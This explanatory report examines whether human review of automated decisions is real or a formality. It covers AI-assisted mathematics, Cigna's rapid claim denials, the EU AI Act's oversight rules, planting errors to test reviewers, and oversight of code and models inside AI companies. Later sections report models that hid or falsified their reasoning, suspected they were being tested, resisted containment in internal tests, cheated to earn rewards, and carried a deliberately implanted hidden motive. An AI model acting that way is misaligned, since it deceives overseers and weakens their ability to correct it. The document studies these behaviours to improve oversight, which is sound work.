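Mathematicians stand to benefit from rules that make their understanding essential. The blogger profbachman argues in *The Leiden Declaration* that the declaration's recommendations do more to protect the culture of mathematics than its values. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that AI disrupts a system that gives prizes and prestige to whoever first solves a hard problem. He notes that finding a ship's longitude once took great skill, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. He considers understanding partly a luxury, but his employer would benefit if others agreed.

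In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans compares what the medallists fear losing to the chance discoveries people made on library shelves before they could search online. Those discoveries were valuable, but hardly anyone would give up online search to get them back.

Some mathematicians openly say that their jobs are at stake. Weinreich asks how they could persuade politicians to fund them if research no longer required mathematicians. This self-interest is a reason to be suspicious of rules that give experts a veto, though it doesn't make the argument for understanding wrong.

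Mathematicians valued understanding long before AI threatened them, which is their best answer to the suspicion that these proposals are self-interested. William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians should judge their success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, also wants to give less credit for being first to prove something, even though Fields medallists largely earned their reputations that way.

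However, mathematicians haven't always acted on this view. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote the other response to the declaration, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently, and he thinks the medallists missed a chance to push for different rewards.

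Mathematicians also disagree about whether understanding is the main goal. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who later joined AGMAI, writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, are more interested in understanding as a way to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group that their attitude is wrong. OpenAI has given him free access to its models, but he says it has never paid him. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), who organised the Leiden workshop, report in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* that some participants were glad to hand tedious proof-writing to computers, while others thought it might be an essential part of the craft.

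One way to test whether a rule is self-serving is to apply it to human work. If mathematicians would reject an AI system's proof because only three people understand it, they should reject a colleague's proof for the same reason. Letting outsiders take the same tests of understanding would also make it harder for a small group to protect its position. Labelling a result as unexplained gives experts much less power than letting them block its release.

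### Rewarding people who explain

David Bessis, a former research mathematician, thinks the problem is what mathematicians reward. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he writes that under his profession's unofficial rules "definitions are worth zero points, expository work counts negative", and the best jobs go to people who prove the hardest theorems. When AI can prove theorems too, a profession that presents theorems as its main product looks replaceable. Bessis believes the profession's real product is understanding, so it should reward the people who provide that understanding.

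His own career is an example. His famous proof brought him prestige, but he considers two definitions in an unpublished paper to be better work. The definitions gave other mathematicians a new language, which they developed into much of a 700-page book, and one of the definitions was key to his proof.

Bessis also describes announcing what he calls his best theorem in a single remark on a conference slide, after he had left academia. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it up, but later realised that by claiming the result he had removed their reason to do so. AI companies do this on a much larger scale when they announce results without explaining them. If mathematicians gave as much credit for a good explanation as for a first proof, people would still have a reason to work on those results.

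Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, suggests how to decide who deserves such credit. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he proposes rewarding "motivated explanations", which show how somebody could have thought of an idea. A proof can introduce a new definition without warning, but a motivated explanation first presents the problem that the definition solves. Judges can ask whether the origin of each new idea is clear. Sanderson admits that this will never be as exact as a Lean check and that the proposal could look self-serving, although his income doesn't depend on academic credit.

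Weinreich doubts that explaining AI proofs will ever be prestigious, because checking thousands of them sounds boring. Weinreich is probably right about routine results, but several mathematicians hurried to explain the Jacobian counterexample within days. AI can also write explanations, which is a bigger problem. If universities start counting explanations as they once counted papers, some people will use AI to produce hundreds of them. Universities would have to reward people for what they can explain without help, which takes longer to assess.

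AGMAI calls for AI companies to fund this work and for existing non-profit institutions to distribute the money. If companies had to pay $20,000 for each result they released without an explanation, OpenAI would have owed about $7.4 million for its 372 results. Finding them cost at most about $370,000, based on the highest rough estimate of $1,000 each. Such a fee would encourage companies to release only results they thought worth explaining. It could also encourage them to keep the others secret, so it would work best if they had to disclose which problems they had solved.

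Some universities may begin to change what they reward. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and agreed that academic incentives must change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also recommends new publication formats for explanations and urges departments to start now on changing how they hire and review people. It warns that these changes may temporarily add to academics' workload when they already have more proofs than they can read.

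## Human review required by law: when understanding becomes a formality

Mathematicians are still debating whether somebody must understand an AI result before others rely on it. In some fields, the law already requires something similar. Many US states, for example, require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. If the doctor just signs what a computer has decided, the insurer has met the requirement only on paper.

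### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum described how this worked at Cigna, an insurer that covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. Cigna had listed the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. Its software, PxDx, checks each claim against the list. If the procedure isn't accepted for the diagnosis, a company doctor signs the denial. Former employees said these doctors saw no patient records and signed in batches. One said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

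According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken about 78 doctors working full-time for two months.

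The reviews were short because real reviews cost money. The system wasn't too complex to review, since any doctor could have understood a list of illnesses and matching tests. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors barely looked at them.

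Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test, which had shown that he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, but he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna eventually paid.

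Appeals like his would catch few errors if, as Cigna expected, only 5% of people appealed. Suppose one in ten of the 300,000 denials was wrong. If 5% of the 30,000 people affected appealed and all of them won, Cigna would correct 1,500 errors and never hear about the other 28,500.

### Cigna's defence and the response of courts and regulators

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay routine claims faster, that its doctors did examine claims, and that, because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody was refused care. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes a further statement that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

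Cigna gave a fuller defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions. It says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It also argues that doctors can work quickly because its coverage policies already reflect the medical research.

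That last argument has some force when a test is useless for everyone with a certain diagnosis, because experts can settle the matter once and reading each patient's file adds little. But it fails when the answer depends on something in the file, as it did for van Terheyden.

Patients had sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't shown which terms of their plans covered their treatment. He also ruled that three of the six patients couldn't challenge PxDx, since Cigna had provided unrebutted evidence that it hadn't used the system on their claims.

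The other three could continue because their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Drozd found that the plan's plain wording didn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also let two patients proceed under a California law that reserves such denials for qualified health professionals, and doubted that a doctor could oversee anything in 1.2 seconds. At this stage a judge has to assume the patients' allegations are true, so Drozd hasn't found that Cigna's doctors actually worked this way.

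Cigna's (2025) formal answer to the complaint disputes even the word "algorithm" but admits that the company has used PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

The case is moving slowly. One of the three remaining patients left in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides would argue until March 2027 over whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

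California's regulator acted sooner, on 8 October 2025, when the Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) announced a $500,000 fine against Cigna for improperly reviewing and denying claims. *12 payers recently fined by states*, from Becker's Payer Issues, attributes the fine to denials for lack of medical necessity "without a physician exercising clinical judgment". Neither the announcement nor the article names PxDx, although the description fits. Cigna's estimated yearly saving from adding the nerve test was nearly five times the fine, so a penalty of this size probably wouldn't persuade an insurer to pay for real reviews.

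### What the EU's AI Act asks of a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires more than a signature. Its Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The article lists what an overseer must be able to do, as appropriate to the system. An organisation that wanted only to look compliant could imitate each of these abilities with little effort.

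| What the overseer must be able to do | A cheap imitation |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | A certificate from a training course |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI | A warning on the screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | An automatic explanation that nobody reads |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | A button that slows the reviewer down |
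| Stop the system safely | A stop button that staff fear to press |

The Act tries to prevent some of this. Organisations that use a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

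It also requires less understanding than Heidari and Mohseni want. An overseer has to understand what the system can do and what its output means, but doesn't have to explain why a particular output is right. A bank employee could meet this standard by knowing that a credit model is unreliable for recent immigrants, without being able to explain why it rejected a particular applicant.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. One covers sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams, scoring people's credit, deciding who gets public benefits, and some police and border work. The other covers AI that helps keep certain regulated products safe, such as lifts and toys. Article 14 was due to apply to the sensitive uses from August 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027. It will now apply to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Because the article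 does not yet apply to either group, nobody can know whether it leads to real oversight.

Article 14 probably wouldn't cover PxDx. The Act's list includes assessing risks and setting prices for health insurance, but not a private insurer's decisions about individual claims. The Act also isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules people wrote, and PxDx appears to be a list that people drew up. A simple program can turn human review into a formality just as easily as an advanced one, so a law that covers only AI leaves out some of these cases.

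European courts may still treat a decision as automated even if a person signs it. An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides. By the same reasoning, an organisation couldn't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score.

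### Whether people can do the job

Even a well-meaning organisation may ask people to do more than they can. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. These policies are based on the assumption that a person can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. Green argues that the evidence contradicts this, because people tend to defer to automated advice, and when they do override it, they often override good advice or introduce their own biases.

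Second, Green objects that these policies can do harm. An agency that wants to use a faulty or controversial system can answer its critics by promising that a human will make the final decision. The promise makes the system look acceptable without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who was supposed to notice.

Suppose an agency would not let a benefits system run unsupervised if more than 2% of its decisions were wrong. A supplier offers one that is wrong 5% of the time, and the agency accepts it because staff will check every decision. If the staff catch 30% of the errors and make none of their own, 3.5% of decisions will still be wrong, which leaves the public worse off than if the agency had kept to its 2% limit. The staff would have to catch at least 60% of the errors to bring the rate down to 2%.

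Two controlled experiments from 2025 support Green's doubts about reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. The first group scored about 85% on average, and the second about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

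If the faulty advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The doctors didn't accept all the advice, or they would have done much worse. But they already had the kind of training Article 14 seems to call for, and it wasn't enough. The experiment was small. It also compared faulty advice with good advice, so it can't show how the doctors would have done without AI.

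Beck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it. The participants weren't professionals with a patient's health at stake, but the result suggests that making disagreement more work than agreement can easily weaken a review, even when reviewers are free to disagree.

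Employers can also do this through their targets. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years. She reviewed cases prepared by nurses and found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the file, preventing an almost certain denial. By her account, her bosses didn't want to hear about such mistakes and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Day was checking nurses' work, not an AI system's, but the same pressure would affect anyone checking a computer's decisions.

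### Why imperfect review may still be worth having

Reviewers can be useful without catching every error. If an AI system makes 500 mistakes a month and its reviewers catch 30% of them, 150 more people get a correct decision each month. Green's objection applies only if the promise of review led an organisation to accept a worse system. If it would have used the same system anyway, even weak review helps, as long as the reviewers don't overturn too many correct decisions.

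A review rule also makes somebody responsible, which gives outsiders something to enforce even when a company has reduced the review to a formality. In the Cigna lawsuit, the patients' claim that Cigna owed them money failed for lack of detail, but they could still pursue the complaint that Cigna had promised, and California law required, a decision by a qualified person. Without that requirement, the patients might have had no case left, and the regulator could not have punished the lack of clinical judgement.

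The responsibility may fall on the wrong person, however. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a machine they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor may sign 60,000 denials a month, but managers chose the software, the targets and the number of doctors. Rules that require a signature should also hold the organisation responsible for giving the signer enough time, information and authority to refuse.

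### How to tell real review from a formality

To check whether a review is real, an inspector can start with the time spent on each case. At a normal reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a 500-word file takes about two minutes to read. A reviewer who approves it in two seconds can't have read it. But a long review time is weak evidence that the reviewer read the file, because they may have left it open while doing something else.

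The override rate, or how often reviewers reject the computer's recommendation, is harder to interpret. A rate near zero may mean that nobody is checking or that the system is very good. Suppose the system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. Reviewers catch a share $c$ of its errors and mistakenly overturn a share $f$ of its correct recommendations. Then

$$\text{override rate}=e\,c+(1-e)\,f$$

Very different reviewers can produce the same rate, so an inspector also needs to measure $c$. The most direct way is to plant errors. Testers add cases whose right answer they know, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and count how many the reviewers catch. They must remove these cases afterwards so that no real person is affected.

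Airports already do something like this. Their X-ray machines can insert a false image of a gun or knife into the picture of a real bag and record whether the screener reports it.

Imagine three insurance offices that each review 10,000 recommended denials a month, of which 500 are wrong. Staff in the careful office read every file. Staff in the rubber-stamping office approve every denial. Managers in the third office have heard that inspectors look for a 5% override rate, so staff leave each file open for four minutes and then reverse one in twenty at random. An inspector plants 100 more errors in each office's files.

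| | Careful office | Rubber-stamping office | Office with a quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 4 minutes | 2 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Overrides among the 10,000 real cases | 495 | 0 | 500 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 0 | about 5 |
| Real errors caught, out of 500 | 400 | 0 | about 25 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 95 | 0 | about 475 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 195 | 500 | about 950 |

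Time per case is enough to identify the rubber-stamping office. But the careful office and the office with a quota have almost the same time per case and override rate, so only the planted errors distinguish them. The office with a quota ends up with nearly twice as many wrong decisions as the office that does nothing. The careful office also needs about 667 hours a month, or roughly four full-time reviewers, while the rubber-stamping office needs less than six hours.

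Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share reviewers catch. If they catch 80 out of 100, their true catch rate probably lies between about 71% and 87%. If they catch 8 out of 10, it could be from about 44% to 97%, a range too wide to tell good reviewers from mediocre ones.

Planted errors should also be rare. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers searching images for a particular object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which half the cases are wrong would therefore make reviewers look much better than they are in daily work. The experiment with doctors in Pakistan may have this problem, since half the recommendations in the faulty group were wrong. Reviewers who know that any batch could contain a planted error also have a reason to stay alert, so regular testing may improve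 the review as well as measure it.

An outside inspector should choose the planted errors, because the organisation could choose ones that anybody would notice. The inspector should include some files with the wrong patient's name, to check whether the reviewer reads at all, and some in which one line of the medical history justifies an unusual test, to check whether the reviewer uses medical judgement. The inspector should also have independent experts look at a sample of the overrides to see how many were mistakes.

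If the 1.2-second figure is right, Cigna's reviews would fail these standards on time alone. Cigna says the figure is wrong. If so, it could show this by publishing the actual times and letting an inspector plant some errors for reviewers to catch.

Planting errors works only if somebody knows the right answer. A doctor can write a realistic case in which a denial would clearly be wrong, but it is hard to plant a subtle mistake in reasoning that nobody understands. Inspectors can partly get around this by altering results that a reliable method has already confirmed. For example, they could change one step in the written explanation of a proof that Lean has checked and see whether a mathematician who claims to understand the proof notices.

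## Inside AI companies: overseeing code and models that nobody has fully read

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. If a model leaves a flaw in the software that trains its successor and nobody notices, the successor may learn the wrong behaviour and then help to train a third model. Hughes and colleagues based their case for learnability largely on oversight, so learnability should matter most inside these companies. People there have to oversee the code that models write and the models themselves, which consist of billions of numbers that no engineer chose.

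### Who still reads the code

Code review used to mean that a colleague read an engineer's proposed change, known as a pull request, before it joined the company's shared code. AI has made these changes much quicker to write. Alphabet reported in early 2026 that AI generated about half of Google's new code. In October 2025 OpenAI said that nearly all its engineers used Codex, its coding agent, and that they merged 70% more pull requests a week. Codex also reviewed almost every pull request.

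Anthropic said in March 2026 that each of its engineers was producing three times as much code as a year earlier and that review had become a bottleneck. It had started using a team of AI agents to look for bugs in nearly every pull request, and the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agents found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. A person still had to approve each change.

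These figures suggest that human reviewers had been missing a lot. They don't show how many bugs remain, because nobody can count the bugs that both the engineer and the agents overlooked. The number of comments is also weak evidence of how many failures the company avoided.

In February 2026 the OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo described an internal product for which Codex had written about a million lines of code in five months. The team began with three engineers. People could review the changes but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one person would need 2,500 hours to read a million lines once, which is roughly the total working time of three people over five months.

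Lopopolo wrote that the code didn't have to suit human taste as long as it was correct, maintainable and legible to the agent in future. So the team still wanted learnable code, but the agent was the one who had to learn from it. That makes sense if the agent will do all the later work, but it could weaken oversight, because the people in charge may no longer be able to tell what the agent has built. The team kept some control by setting rules for how parts of the program could depend on one another and having software enforce them, so an engineer could know the overall structure without reading every line.

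The pressure on human reviewers has probably grown since. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate a roughly twelvefold benefit from internal models. Suppose an engineer used to spend a tenth of each week reading colleagues' code. If everyone's output grew 12 times, reading it all with the same care would take 1.2 weeks of work every week. The staff's rough estimate doesn't measure the amount of code, but reading even five times as much code would take half the week.

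### What tests and AI reviewers can miss

Companies also rely on automated tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Earlier in 2026, METR asked maintainers of well-known open-source projects to review changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were only badly written, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones probably do better.

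Direct measurements of defects are less conclusive. In December 2025 CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI reviewer, compared 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those that AI had helped write. CodeRabbit counted the problems with its own tool, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A 2025 survey by Google's DORA research programme found that teams that used AI more tended to release software faster but less reliably. Neither study was done inside a leading AI company, where engineers have better models and more practice with them.

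A second AI helps less as a reviewer if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, an engineer might ask a model for a program that deletes accounts nobody has used for a year. If the model misreads this as accounts created more than a year ago, it may write both the program and its tests from that misreading, and every test will pass. Another copy of the model may misread the request in the same way when it reviews the work. A person who sees only the test results and the approval would then have no reason to object, and the company would delete the accounts of long-standing customers who still use them.

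If two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%, or 40 out of 1,000 bugs. If they always miss the same bugs, 200 get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. AI models from the same company share much of their training, so the number that two of them both miss probably lies somewhere in between. A company could estimate it by planting errors and counting how many get past both models.

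Engineers may also lose the skills they need to check this work. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Some worried that relying on Claude would weaken the skills they needed to supervise it. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is a reason to take that worry seriously, because the programmers who used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors.

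### From explaining a whole model to translating its activity

People can read code if they have enough time, but they learn almost nothing from reading a model's numbers. Hughes and colleagues hoped that automated interpretability, in which AI systems help to explain other AI systems, could keep pace as models became more complex. Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour.

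The team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

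Part of the reason is urgency. Overseers have mostly read what a model writes, including its reasoning before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

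Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one of the translation tools. While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers train two copies of the model, one to turn an activation into a written explanation and the other to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the explanation must have carried much of the original information.

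A common score for this is the fraction of variance explained. With $x$ for the original activation, $\hat x$ for the rebuilt one and $\bar x$ for the average activation, it is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the copy rebuilds every activation perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

An overseer can use the explanations to look for things a model hasn't written down. One safety test gave Claude the chance to take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The explanations suggested that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never wrote that it did. On a popular coding benchmark the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations. If these explanations are right, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

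Anthropic also tried the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden motive. The motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and auditors had to identify the motive behind them. Auditors with the tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the data that had implanted the motive. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Even auditors with the tool failed in at least 85% of attempts, and a real hidden motive might be harder to find than one that causes dozens of odd habits.

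### When a translation is wrong

The explanations can be false. Anthropic found that they sometimes describe details missing from the text the model was reading. Researchers can catch such errors by looking at the text, but they can't easily check a claim about the model's reasoning. They therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm important findings by other methods.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training rewards explanations for helping the other copy of the model rebuild the activations, and doesn't explicitly reward them for being understandable or faithful. That copy is in effect a proxy observer, and explanations that help it may mislead a person. For example, if explanations always said "cooking" when the text was about dogs and "dogs" when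 it was about cooking, the copy could learn the swap and rebuild the activations well, but a human reader would get the topic wrong every time.

An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that something like this can happen. Before the main training, developers train the tool on Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking about each of many short texts. The experimenters trained one version on normal guesses and another on guesses they had asked Claude to make false. A newer Claude model then judged whether each claim in the two versions' explanations was plausible, meaning true of the text.

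| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Variance explained afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The version that began with false guesses rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal version, though more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Training also made the normal version less truthful. One likely reason is that most of the useful information was in the last part of each explanation, which usually quoted the final word correctly. A version trained on that part alone reached 0.67.

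The experiment used a small, old model and little data. Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Its claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, and its claims about details 24% of the time. Its score for rebuilding activations was only 0.61, so a higher score doesn't guarantee truer explanations. More encouragingly, when the experimenters ended every starting guess with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, training soon removed it, so the tool doesn't just repeat whatever Claude first taught it.

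Lindsey is similarly cautious about such tools. Anthropic already monitors deployed models with systems based on them, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. They are useful as an extra source of warnings because they can pick up problems that don't show in what a model writes.

The amount of text the tools generate also limits how much they can cover. They produce hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation they translate. At 300 per activation, explaining every step of a 10,000-step transcript would take three million, far more than a person could read. A probe, which is a small program that looks for one known pattern in the activations, requires less computation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to earn a reward. A probe can alert an overseer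 to a case, but it doesn't explain what happened, and it covers only the problems its designers looked for.

### Whether full explanation is still possible

Some researchers think the field is giving up too soon. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that models pack unrelated ideas together in the same neurons, the small units that make up a network. In one early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

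Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found supporting evidence in language models. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output, not only what activates it. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, two inputs that have little in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated ideas at once about 1% of the time or less.

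This is good news for understanding a model's parts, but people also need to understand how the parts work together. The model with the "John" neuron is small by current standards, yet it has about 459,000 such neurons. Looking at each one for a minute would take a person almost four years of full-time work, without studying any connections between them. Dividing the work among more people wouldn't solve this, just as it wouldn't for the 200-terabyte proof. Cammarata suggests using AI agents to run the experiments on a large scale, which is close to what Hughes and colleagues hoped for. People would then have to rely on the agents' summary, and would need a way to check it.

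### Measuring models that do research

Companies can also oversee a model by measuring what it can do. If it can't yet carry out AI research alone, for example, they may need fewer precautions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and for public models it has reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

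At that rate it would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Having three people attempt each of 50 such tasks would take about 20 years of expert labour. By the time they finished, nobody would be using the model any more. Evaluators could instead estimate how long people would take, which is quicker but less certain.

Tasks that call for judgement are hard to score, however long they take. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So people still have to design many of the tests, and the models are improving much faster than people can write new ones.

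METR also examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It concluded that progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Cotra estimates that researchers would have to be roughly ten times as productive to double the pace of progress. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for those improvements, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, and researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the figure to ten because new ideas also get harder to find.

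Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. METR was still allowed to say when the missing evidence mattered to its conclusions. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

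An earlier review shows that outsiders who see a company's reasoning can find flaws in it even when they agree with the conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report, but its own tests supported the conclusion.

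### Whether to release models that staff don't trust

Some people inside the companies doubt that these methods are good enough. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it. Some insiders think these problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

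The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't show what share of employees agree with them. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But the sources' account of hidden reasoning fits what Lindsey published under his own name nine days later.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. It also said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

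Anthropic's point matters because staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would slow the release of models without slowing their production. A company could keep using a model to write code and train its successor, even though nobody outside had studied it. Outside researchers would have fewer chances to find the model's faults, and the company would have an advantage over competitors who lacked it. Releasing a dangerous model could be worse, since anyone could then misuse it. If employees are right that nobody can control these models, only a pause in both training and internal use would give people time to catch up.

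### Why a proof checker can't settle these questions

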